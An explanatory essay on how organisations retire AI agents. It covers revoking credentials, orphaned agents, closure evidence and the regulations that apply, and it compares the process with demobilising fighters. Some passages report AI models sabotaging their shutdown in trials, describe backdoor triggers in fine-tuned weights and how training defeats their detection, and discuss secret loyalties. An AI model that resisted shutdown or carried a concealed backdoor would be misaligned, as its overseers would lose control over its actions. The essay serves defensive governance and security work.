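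On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarizing an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it disabled the models worldwide. The policy institute CEPA reports that the government later lifted the ban suddenly. Both models returned on 1 July, within three weeks of the shutdown, according to an October 2026 article in Lawfare.

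The order shows how quickly a withdrawal can take effect when one company controls access to the weights, and why a customer should not treat a withdrawal as the retirement of its own agents. If the purchasing agent had used Fable 5, the nightly job would have failed for almost three weeks. The agent could then have resumed ordering seals without any decision by the pump company, because its token and memory file would still have been in place. If the harness had been set to switch to another model when the first was unavailable, the job might have run every night.

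Developers have no such control over open weights, which anyone can download and run. A developer can remove the files from its website and stop issuing updates, but it cannot delete copies on other people's computers. If researchers discover a backdoor in an open model, the developer can only publish a warning and a corrected version, and each user has to decide whether to replace the old one.

A downloaded copy of the weights gives nobody access to the pump company's accounts, however, because it comes without a credential.

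## How an agent is retired, and what would prove it

An organisation issues credentials to an agent's identity, the directory entry that names the agent and records what it may use. Cancelling the credentials leaves that entry in place, so the organisation can still issue new credentials to it.

### Revocation and deprovisioning

Writing for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online sign-in, South distinguishes revocation from deprovisioning. Revocation ends an agent's current access, while deprovisioning permanently removes its identity and all its entitlements. If a company only revokes an agent's access, the agent may keep its registration and trust relationships, and South calls this a "dormant but persistent threat".

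A registration is a service's record of the agent's software as a client. A trust relationship is a standing arrangement, such as a logistics firm's agreement to accept any agent verified through the pump company's directory. After the IT department revokes the purchasing agent's tokens, a supplier's portal may still list the agent as an approved client, and the agent's name may still be on the access list for a folder of engineering drawings. The agent can't use these entries without a token, but an attacker with an administrator's password, or a colleague who reruns an old set-up script, may need only one new token to restore the access.

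South recommends deleting an agent's identity from the company's central directory through SCIM, a standard that companies already use to add and remove employees' accounts. The deletion should also invalidate the agent's credentials. The directory then notifies every outside organisation that relied on it, so that each can remove the agent from its access lists. Staff hand over or shut down any files and databases the agent owned. On a consumer service, the user starts the process by deleting the agent.

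When South wrote in October 2025, the SCIM extension that gives agents their own type of record, with named owners, was still a draft. South expects a deletion to purge the agent irrevocably from every connected system, but the SCIM standard allows a service to keep a deleted record as long as it answers every later request for that record with "not found". A "not found" answer therefore shows only that nobody can reach the record through SCIM.

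The agent may also have identities that aren't in the company's directory. MCP has allowed software to register itself with a server without any link to an accountable organisation, and the company can't delete a registration it doesn't know about.

### Orphaned agents

Demobilization changes a fighter's official status, but his commander may still be able to call on him. An orphaned agent, by contrast, has lost its tie to a human but can still act. The former buyer can no longer correct the note about seals, and nobody else has taken on the job.

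*Untracked Agent Decommissioning*, an entry in the security vendor Pillar Security's catalogue of AI risks, gives the example of a company that drops a pilot agent but leaves its identity, MCP server connections and nightly task active for months.

A supplier that receives strange orders from such an agent may be unable to find out who runs it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes placing a distinctive piece of content, called a canary, where the agent will read it, such as in a message or on a web page. The company that provides the agent's AI service can then look for the canary and trace it to a session and an account. The study tested this on agents that held conversations, browsed the web or took part in hacking exercises. But the account may belong to the buyer who resigned, in which case the trace leads to a former employee rather than an accountable owner.

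There do not seem to be good figures on how common orphaned agents are, but many companies have agents that will eventually need retiring. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* reports that KPMG, which sells advice on adopting AI, put the adoption of AI agents at 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, based on a survey of more than 200 senior leaders at US companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion.

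Saviynt, which sells identity-management software, reports that orphaned and inactive non-human identities play a part in about 20 per cent of insider-related breaches, according to Roval AI's *Agent decommissioning*. Those identities include service accounts that no AI agent ever used. The figure is also a share of breaches, so we can't use it to work out what share of retired agents can still act. A researcher could measure that by randomly picking agents from companies' lists of retired ones and, with permission, testing whether their credentials still work.

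OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, ranks improper offboarding first in its *Non-Human Identities Top 10* for 2025. Because OWASP doesn't sell identity software, its ranking is more useful than a vendor's warning. But the list covers all kinds of service accounts and keys, and it doesn't count orphaned agents.

### What official texts require

The European Union's AI Act deals mainly with AI systems that go wrong. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting the system back from the organisations that have it, taking it out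 of service or disabling its use.

These rules were not written for a company that no longer wants a working agent, and ordering spare parts is not normally a high-risk use under the Act. A company that uses a high-risk system must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, so it can't wipe everything on the day it retires the system. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment.

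The US standards agency NIST covers ordinary retirement in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. Under the framework, organisations should have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely and make someone responsible for deactivating systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. The framework is voluntary and doesn't set out the technical steps. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorization for AI agents and invited comments. The paper proposes a project and sets no requirements.

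US lawmakers have also considered a "kill switch" law that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down high-risk systems, according to Popovski's *AI kill switch no silver bullet*. Popovski argues that relying on such a switch undermines accountability. A developer's switch would also leave a customer's tokens, schedules and queued orders in place, as the temporary withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 would have.

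The Australian Government's *Decommission* is more specific about agents. It requires agencies to shut down an agent's processes securely, decommission its own data or memory, and remove or repurpose the tools, logs and resources unique to it. These steps cover much of what an agency controls directly, but the document doesn't mention delegated tokens or work already sent to an outside service. An agency also has to make sure that removing logs doesn't destroy records it must keep.

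In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand released joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The advice is about deployment, but a company can retire an agent more easily if it has planned from the start how to undo the agent's actions.

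### Counting discharges and checking behaviour

A company can satisfy many of these texts by recording that it followed a procedure. DDR programmes have a similar problem. Critics say the programmes often treat outputs, such as the number of weapons collected, as the only benchmarks of success, according to GSDRC's *What is disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration (DDR)?*.

The United Nations' *Monitoring and Evaluation of DDR* (2022) separates three levels of results. Outputs are what a programme delivers, such as the number of people it has disarmed or trained. Outcomes are the short- and medium-term effects, such as the percentage of ex-combatants who have reintegrated into civilian life. Impact includes longer-term effects, such as a change in the likelihood that war will resume. Programmes need indicators at all three levels, and most indicators need a baseline, a measurement from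 before the work began. When monitors can't measure a result directly, they can use proxies, such as violence and the number of weapons confiscated as proxies for improved security.

The number of tokens revoked is an output of an agent's retirement, and the outcome is whether anything can still place an order on the former buyer's authority. The company's baseline is the agent's normal activity, so if the agent used to place three orders a month, a week without orders shows very little.

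The company can test the outcome directly by trying the old token, whereas nobody could responsibly ask a former commander to call his men back to war to test whether they still obey him. The United Nations acknowledges that it lacks strong evidence about what works in disarmament, demobilization and reintegration, so its monitoring advice supports measuring results more than it supports any particular way of achieving them.

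### Four kinds of closure evidence

Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a technical note from the RISU Institute, proposes a way to check an agent's decommissioning. Zhu and Wang explain that Lee sorts the evidence into authority, execution, commitment and operational state. For the purchasing agent, the company might have to show that:

- Authority: nobody can use, renew or delegate the agent's old permissions.
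- Execution: no process, schedule or queued job is still working for the agent.
- Commitments: every order, payment and reservation has finished, been cancelled or passed to a named person.
- Operational state: the company has deleted, archived or handed over every memory file, checkpoint and setting.

The organisation first writes down what closure requires. A verifier then checks whether the evidence it receives meets that specification. The verifier doesn't stop the agent, block its requests or collect the evidence. Zhu and Wang's protocol handles those tasks for the agent's authority, and they suggest that a verifier like Lee's could check the results.

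As with a quiescence certificate, the answer is only as good as the list of services and records it covers. The company should settle that list before the shutdown begins, preferably with help from someone who didn't build the agent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends that researchers repairing an agent's memory define beforehand what they will test, so that they don't count only the items their method happened to fix.

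*AI Debris* (2026) warns of "paper compliance", in which governance looks strong in documents but doesn't work in practice. It proposes a decommissioning protocol to make a retired system's remaining effects easier to trace and review, but leaves validating its indicators to future research.

Existing products may not produce the necessary evidence either. Kovrr's *Decommissioning AI Agents* distinguishes tools that confirm an agent has no credentials left from tools that only log a request to revoke them. It cites reporting that none of the agent identity frameworks that major security vendors launched at the 2026 RSA Conference could provide that confirmation. Kovrr sells risk-management software, so it has an interest in finding gaps in the market, but a buyer can easily check which kind of tool a product is during a demonstration.

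### Retiring the purchasing agent

Wang (2026) notes in *AI Agents Retire Too* that there are many guides to deploying agents but few to retiring them. In a planned retirement, the pump company could work through eight steps while the buyer is still employed.

| Step | What the company does | Evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name an owner | The head of purchasing takes over the agent and a list of its parts | A signed register entry, and a change the new owner has made to the schedule | The list is incomplete |
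| 2. Stop new grants | The issuer stops renewals and delegations, and IT staff disable the nightly job | A refused renewal | Existing tokens still work |
| 3. Fence the services | Each service rejects new requests that rely on the buyer's approval | A refused test order and a log entry for the fence | A service missing from the list has no fence |
| 4. Drain or cancel work | The owner deals with every open payment, order and reservation | A receipt or confirmed cancellation for each | An outside firm acknowledges a cancellation but carries on |
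| 5. Revoke | The issuer cancels the agent's tokens and those of any sub-agent with no other authority | Refusals from the issuer and the services | The agent copied another credential into a file |
| 6. Delete or archive state | Staff deal with each copy of the memory, checkpoints and settings | A list of copies and what staff did with each | A paraphrase or backup survives |
| 7. Remove the identity | The directory deletes the agent and notifies outside organisations | "Not found" from the directory and confirmation from each organisation | The agent registered itself elsewhere |
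| 8. Watch for activity | The owner reviews attempts to use the old authority | A log of attempts, including refused ones | Whatever remains has not tried to act yet |

In an emergency, such as the theft of the agent's tokens, the company should revoke the tokens immediately and deal with unfinished work afterwards. In a planned retirement, revoking them first can make the unfinished work harder to deal with.

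### When the owner leaves first

If the company closes the buyer's account before anyone takes over the agent, what happens to the agent depends on how the company set up its identity. South describes one model in which the agent's identity comes from the user's session and another in which the agent has its own service account.

If an agent's identity is tied to the buyer, closing the account may cut the agent off in the middle of a job. Suppose the invoice sub-agent has paid 12 of 30 invoices. The other 18 suppliers are still waiting, the reservation for 200 seals is open, and there may be nobody at the company with permission to cancel it.

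If the agent has its own service account, it can keep running with no one responsible for it. Requests for approval and warnings about failed payments go to a closed mailbox. Colleagues who find the nightly job may leave it running because they don't know what depends on it.

The logs may add to the confusion. South notes that many systems record an agent's action as if the user had taken it. An investigator might find the former buyer's name on an order placed a month after the buyer left. Recording the person and the agent separately would avoid this. South also recommends automating transfers of ownership so that an agent's management doesn't depend on one user.

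Besides being named in the register, the new owner needs permission to change the schedule, cancel orders and receive alerts. The new owner should use each of these powers once before the buyer leaves, so that the buyer can still help if the new owner can't, for example, disable the nightly job.

### From the fence to the last token

The company blocks the agent from using its services before clearing unfinished work, so that the agent can't add more. Payments the bank has already accepted can finish. The owner then uses their own authority to approve any remaining invoices the company owes, and cancels the rest.

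The owner's checks depend on how far each task has progressed. As Zhu and Wang explain, staff can often discard a task that the agent has only proposed. An accepted task may already have entries in a queue, and a running task may have passed credentials to other programs. When a task is about to complete a purchase, a cancellation may arrive too late to prevent it, so the owner has to ask the supplier whether the purchase or the cancellation came first.

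The company should block a retired agent's actions as well as notify it. Igor Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) found that notices and status checks helped agents respect a change in their authority. But the company might withdraw authority just after an agent's last check, so the service must check the agent's authority again at the moment it makes a change the agent requested. Recovery also needs its own authorised route, so before revoking the agent's tokens, the company should confirm that the owner can cancel the seal reservation without them.

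An administrator can test whether revocation worked by trying each old token on a harmless request that the token used to allow. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) used a similar test to compare two access systems for coding agents that differed only in whether they closed access after use. Both had the same task success and made the same decisions before closure, so the closing step explained any difference in the access that remained. In six cases, the test wrote once using a temporary permission, then tried the same permission again after closure. In another six, a language model received a malicious instruction to reuse its old access. Santos-Grueiro concludes that closure removes the temporary authority.

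The pump company needs a similar control. A request to the ordering system with an old token might fail because the address was mistyped or the system is down, so the administrator should send the same request with a valid token and check that the system accepts it.

### Memory, identity and records

Deleting an agent's state is weaker evidence of retirement than revoking a token, because an old instruction may survive in a form nobody recognises. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes it as an open problem how an agent that changes with experience could prove that deleted information no longer affects what it retrieves, plans or does. A clean test result right after deletion doesn't show what will happen once the agent starts updating its memory again.

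The survey also notes that recovery doesn't have to mean deleting everything that came from a bad instruction. Staff might correct a supplier list, limit which agents may use a script, and keep the old memory file as restricted evidence. The record of what they did with each item is part of the proof of closure.

The company should delete the agent's identity near the end, because staff use it to find everything else. Access lists, tokens and log entries may refer to the agent only by an identifier. If the company deletes the directory entry first, an administrator who later finds that identifier on an access list may not be able to tell what it belonged to.

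Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, lets developers attach a "finalizer" to a record. A request to delete the record then only marks it for deletion until the required clean-up is complete. The pump company's directory could similarly keep the agent's entry, with all its access disabled, until the owner has evidence from the first six steps. The company should then archive the identifier and never give it to another agent, in case an old access list still contains it.

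### How long to watch

The company should watch for longer than the longest delay in anything the agent might have left behind. If one of its jobs ran every quarter, a month without activity would be little comfort. A simple calculation shows why. If something left behind has the same chance p of acting each night, independently of other nights, the chance of seeing nothing for n nights is:

P(no activity) = (1 − p)ⁿ

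If an agent acts on one night in ten, on average, the chance of 30 quiet nights is about 4 per cent. That chance rises to about 72 per cent if the agent acts on one night in 90. Real schedules are more regular than these figures assume, so staff should read the schedules they can find and use the watch to catch any they missed.

An agent can also stop acting for purely technical reasons. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, agents running on Qwen and Gemma models often reached their execution limits before publishing their work, even in control runs where nothing was wrong with their authority. An agent's failure to publish therefore couldn't show that it had recognised a revocation. At the pump company, a log with no new entries might mean that the retirement worked, or that the server that runs the nightly job was down for repairs.

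The owner should watch for refused requests as well as completed orders. If the ordering system rejects a request from the old agent, the block on its access has worked, but something is still trying to order seals. The owner then has to find the source, remove it and restart the watch.

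## Does the comparison with combatants hold?

The pump company's eight steps assume that an agent can go on causing orders after its official retirement, much as a discharged fighter can go on answering to his commander. Written out in full, that comparison is an argument with four premises:

1. Discharge changes a fighter's official status and can leave his other relations in place.
2. Those relations can bring back the old conduct.
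3. Revoking an agent's credentials and declaring it retired is a discharge of this kind.
4. Agents have relations or properties that play the same part as a fighter's remaining ties.

The conclusion is that formal retirement does not by itself end command over an agent.

No published work seems to compare DDR with the retirement of AI agents, so the argument has probably not yet been defended or attacked in print. The nearest precedent is *An Introduction to Cyber Peacekeeping* (Robinson, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which asks how the UN could disarm, demobilize and reintegrate human hackers after a cyber war. An analysis from Uppsala University (2026) compares military AI with biological weapons and draws on the history of arms control, a different tradition from DDR. *Decommissioning military AI systems* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announces a two-year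 project on how such systems should be retired but does not mention fighters. *AI Debris* reaches a similar conclusion without drawing on demobilization, arguing that removing a model or ending a contract can leave biased decisions and dependent workflows behind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. S and T are alike in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T plausibly has Q or something similar. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. Some such arguments establish very little. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned that because other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, it was "not unreasonable" to think that they might have living creatures too.

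Unlike Reid, the pump company can check directly, by trying an old token. The result is stronger evidence than anything it could infer from Liberia or Colombia. The comparison with fighters is more useful for suggesting what to look for, because researchers who study ex-combatants have had to separate the influence of rank from that of money, friendship and habit.

### What the evidence on fighters supports

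Premise 1 claims only that command ties can survive discharge, and some clearly do. One could object that the UN's definition of demobilization includes separation from command, so a fighter who still answers to his commander is not fully demobilized, and discharge is not to blame. But officials hand over the discharge card without checking for separation, and in a militia like the Kamajors, patrons had a hold on young men before the war began.

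The claim that these relations can bring back the old conduct needs even more qualification. Felipe went back to fight when El Gato called him, which is enough to make it true. But Renamo's network lasted through two decades of relative peace, and very few Liberians answered the later call to fight in Côte d'Ivoire. A surviving tie usually brought people back to fighting only when there was also money or a local threat.

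Formal retirement doesn't guarantee that command over an agent has ended, but nothing in the research on fighters suggests that most retired agents are still under command. Ex-combatants' reoffending rates can't be applied to agents either, because they depend on things that don't affect agents, such as family ties and the appeal of illegal mining when gold prices are high.

### A certificate and a refused token

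The obvious objection to treating an agent's retirement as a discharge is that a discharge certificate doesn't restrain anyone. A man can pick up a rifle the same day he receives his card. But once the ordering system rejects the purchasing agent's token, the agent can't use that token to place an order, even if the note about seals contains a clear instruction to do so. Revoking the token would therefore be closer to disarmament, and more effective than most disarmament.

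Robinson and colleagues' discussion of hackers supports this objection. Confiscating attack software fails because its owner can download another copy. Confiscating laptops takes away something that ex-combatants need for civilian life, and people in rich countries can easily replace a laptop. Robinson and colleagues would combine the voluntary surrender of tools with a more promising option, "viability disarmament". This means closing the weaknesses that an attack depends on, so that nobody has to find every copy of the weapon. A service that rejects a revoked token protects itself in much the same way, even if the company doesn't know how many copies of the token exist.

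But this protection covers only the services that check. It does not extend to offline signature checks, queued messages or ordinary cryptocurrency wallets.

The objection also leaves out the other half of the premise, the declaration that an agent is retired. That declaration doesn't block anything, and in one way it does less than a fighter's discharge. Robinson and colleagues give demobilization a mental goal as well as a physical one: the fighter should come to think of himself as a civilian. A certificate might help with that, and officials and employers can use it to decide how to treat him. An entry in the company's register affects only the staff who read it and any software that checks it, unless someone also puts the notice in the agent's context. Premise 3 is therefore true of the declaration, but true of revocation only where a service doesn't enforce the revocation.

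### What is left after deletion

Premise 4 faces a more basic objection. A discharged fighter goes home, needs an income and may miss his comrades, and any of these can keep him close to his old commander. A deleted instance doesn't need an income or miss anyone, and it can't receive orders because its process has ended.

Whether the agent has gone too depends on what counts as the agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) take up this question in *How to Count AIs* because a legal penalty can deter an AI only if the penalty falls on the AI that misbehaved. They look for the unit that pursues a coherent set of goals. That unit might be one instance, every copy of a model, several different models working together, or weights combined with a memory. If all copies of a model share the same goals, ending one conversation hardly counts as a shutdown, because the other copies keep running. If each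 conversation has its own goals, ending it shuts down the agent, and storing the weights preserves something other than that agent.

Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that some models behave differently if they have no other copies. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. This is weak evidence that copies matter, because telling the models they would never run again might have had the same effect by itself.

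Command depends less than punishment on whether the same agent survives. A fighter's tie to his commander ends when the fighter dies, but the next agent to read the file may carry out the buyer's stored instruction about seals. The instruction can outlast both the agent that received it and the buyer's employment. This is the best reply to the objection, and it doesn't require the old instance to have survived in any sense.

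Income is a harder problem for the premise. Agents do depend on a resource, since, as Arbel and colleagues point out, an AI cannot run without compute. But a hungry fighter looks for someone to feed him and may return to his commander, whereas the purchasing agent stops running when nobody pays for its compute.

That difference could shrink if agents controlled money. Arbel and colleagues propose companies that humans would own and AIs would run, with their own property and computing power. They expect the AI managers to guard these resources because the managers would need them to achieve their goals. Anyone who could cut off such a company's funds might have leverage over its managers that the former buyer never had over the purchasing agent.

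### Time and scale

Ties between people tend to fade, as Moskos saw among soldiers returning from Vietnam, but a model's weights and the note about seals would both be unchanged after ten years in storage. UNIDIR points out that decommissioning software differs from decommissioning other equipment because software does not wear out physically.

The surroundings do change. Tokens expire, suppliers replace their portals, and the firm that sells the seals may close, so an old instruction can stop working without anyone cancelling it. It can also start working again if someone restores what it needs. A company that simply waits for the instruction to stop working may never know whether it still works.

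Scale also makes agents a bigger problem than the comparison suggests. A commander has to reach his fighters directly or through deputies, and each of them can refuse, but a disposition in a model's weights is present in every agent that uses them. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a fictional scenario in which a foreign intelligence service tampers with one coding model in 2028 and so introduces flaws into software at banks, defence contractors and government agencies. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Malice in Agentland* that one compromised base model could already affect thousands of deployments, because a few suppliers dominate the AI market.

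Repairs can spread just as widely. A developer that hosts its own model can replace it for every customer, whereas a reintegration programme has to work with each fighter.

### Inspection and erasure

The pump company can open the agent's memory file, search it for the buyer's instructions and delete them, whereas nobody can search a fighter's mind for his commander's orders. Reading the agent's weights is much harder, but sometimes possible.

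Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for hidden triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the original it came from and measures how strongly the changes act on each token in the vocabulary. It then checks whether that value is unusual:

score = (value in the suspect model − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

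The clean models are a few harmless fine-tunes of the same original. They are essential because fine-tuning a given model tends to produce high values for many of the same tokens, whatever the training was for. In one test the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

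An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained models to keep this score low, the method missed the trigger every time, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Finding a trigger also doesn't remove the backdoor. After Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. The method is untested on models much above a billion parameters, and Khilar cites a related detection method that got much worse as models grew.

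The claim that people can inspect and erase software is therefore mostly right for an agent's files, if they can find every copy, but much less reliable for its weights. If the company doesn't need the weights, it can still delete its own copies without understanding them.

### The missing counterpart to reintegration

Reintegration, the longest stage of DDR, has no clear equivalent for agents. The UN's 2022 module, *IDDRS 4.30 Reintegration*, describes a process involving individuals, families and communities, in which people have to deal with trauma, identity and acceptance by their neighbours. The pump company doesn't need to do any of this for the purchasing agent.

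Giving the agent a new job is perhaps the closest equivalent, and UNIDIR plans to study repurposing as a form of decommissioning. But a job helps a veteran partly because it replaces what his commander used to provide. A new task doesn't loosen an agent's connection to its old principal, and that connection remains if the agent keeps its memory file.

This makes much of the practical advice about ex-combatants irrelevant to agents. Programmes find it hard to choose between breaking up a network and winning over its commander because fighters value their ties and may resist losing them. The pump company doesn't need to offer anyone a business grant to delete a schedule. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, which is a good reason to put the controls outside the agent, but not a reason to bargain with the former buyer.

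### A verdict on each component

Premise 4 treats a fighter's remaining ties as one thing, but the five components of a command tie fare differently.

| Component of a command tie | Candidate counterpart | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Permissions and credentials | Holds in part | A credential may outlast the declaration of retirement, but services that check it can make it useless |
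| Control of needed resources | Compute and funds | Fails | Payment determines whether an agent runs, not whose instructions it follows |
| Working channel of communication | Queues, schedules and messages | Holds | Instructions stored before a shutdown have produced actions afterwards |
| Loyalty or shared identity | A trained preference for one principal | Holds in part | Someone who controls the training can create one, but ordinary use of a model with fixed weights cannot |
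| Trained habit | Other trained behaviour | Holds | Every later agent built on the same weights has the same tendencies |

Formal authority works almost in reverse for soldiers and AI agents. A soldier's discharge immediately ends his captain's authority over him, but the other components of the command tie may survive. An AI agent's credentials keep working after it is declared retired, until they expire or someone revokes them. Once they stop working, the other components may be unable to produce an order.

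The conclusion about resources would change if agents had to earn their own compute. Today, a former buyer might keep an agent running by paying for it privately, but the agent would still follow the instructions in its context, regardless of who paid.

Loyalty is the most disputed case. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the awareness and independence needed for the most sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model finds its own ways to help someone without waiting for a trigger. They expected this might change soon, and models have been improving quickly.

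A model can also come to favor one person without anyone planning it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* gives the example of Grok 4, a model built by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. The former buyer, unlike Musk, had no part in building the model.

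The former buyer can use the agent's trained habits to control it only if there is also a working channel, such as the memory file that holds the note about seals.

### Old weights under a new owner

Suppose the pump company ran its own model, which it had fine-tuned on the purchasing agent's records. It retires the agent, completes all eight steps and sells the weights to a company that makes valves. The valve company gives the model an empty memory and new tokens, and uses it for its own purchasing.

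The former buyer has no command over the new agent, because the old tokens no longer work and the buyer's notes are not in the new agent's context. The pump company can truthfully keep the buyer listed as "retired" in its register.

However, the trained habits came with the weights. If fine-tuning taught the model to prefer one seal firm, the valve company's agent may prefer it too, with no note explaining why. Such a preference is more like a marksman's skill than a command tie, because it remains after the person who first used it has gone.

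The new owner may also use the model for a different purpose. Uppsala University warns that someone could take a model built for logistics and use it to select military targets. The danger would then come from the new owner, and cutting every tie to the former buyer would not reduce it.

A backdoor would change the result. Suppose an attacker had tampered with the pump company's training data so that a certain phrase in a supplier's email makes the model send out payment details. The phrase has no effect while the weights are in storage. Once the valve company connects the model to its email and accounts, the attacker can send the model the phrase by email, and the new tokens give the model the authority to act on it.

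*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that whether a model's output becomes an unauthorised action depends on the permissions and software around the model. The valve company would supply the missing parts of the attacker's command tie, much as a political patron's money can let a former commander raise fighters again.

The valve company's own training may not remove a backdoor from the model. Boisvert and colleagues tested agents that leaked user information when a trigger appeared. After the agents were trained further on thousands of clean examples, the trigger still worked more than 90 per cent of the time. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), retraining a model on an unrelated task, classifying news articles, reduced the success rate of a planted behaviour to about 40 per cent. The retrained model classified articles almost exactly as well as a clean one, so an ordinary performance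 check would have missed the problem. Huang and colleagues found that training aimed at backdoors worked better, but the valve company would have to know to use it.

Before the sale, the valve company should ask for the original model and the training records as well as the fine-tuned weights. It could compare the two models to look for suspicious changes, or start again from the original, without the pump company's fine-tuning. The records might reveal poisoned examples, or only the hundreds of orders to one seal firm. The valve company should also leave behind the memory file and the nightly job. If it takes over the whole installation to save time, it will inherit the former buyer's instruction, and its new tokens will let the agent carry that instruction out.
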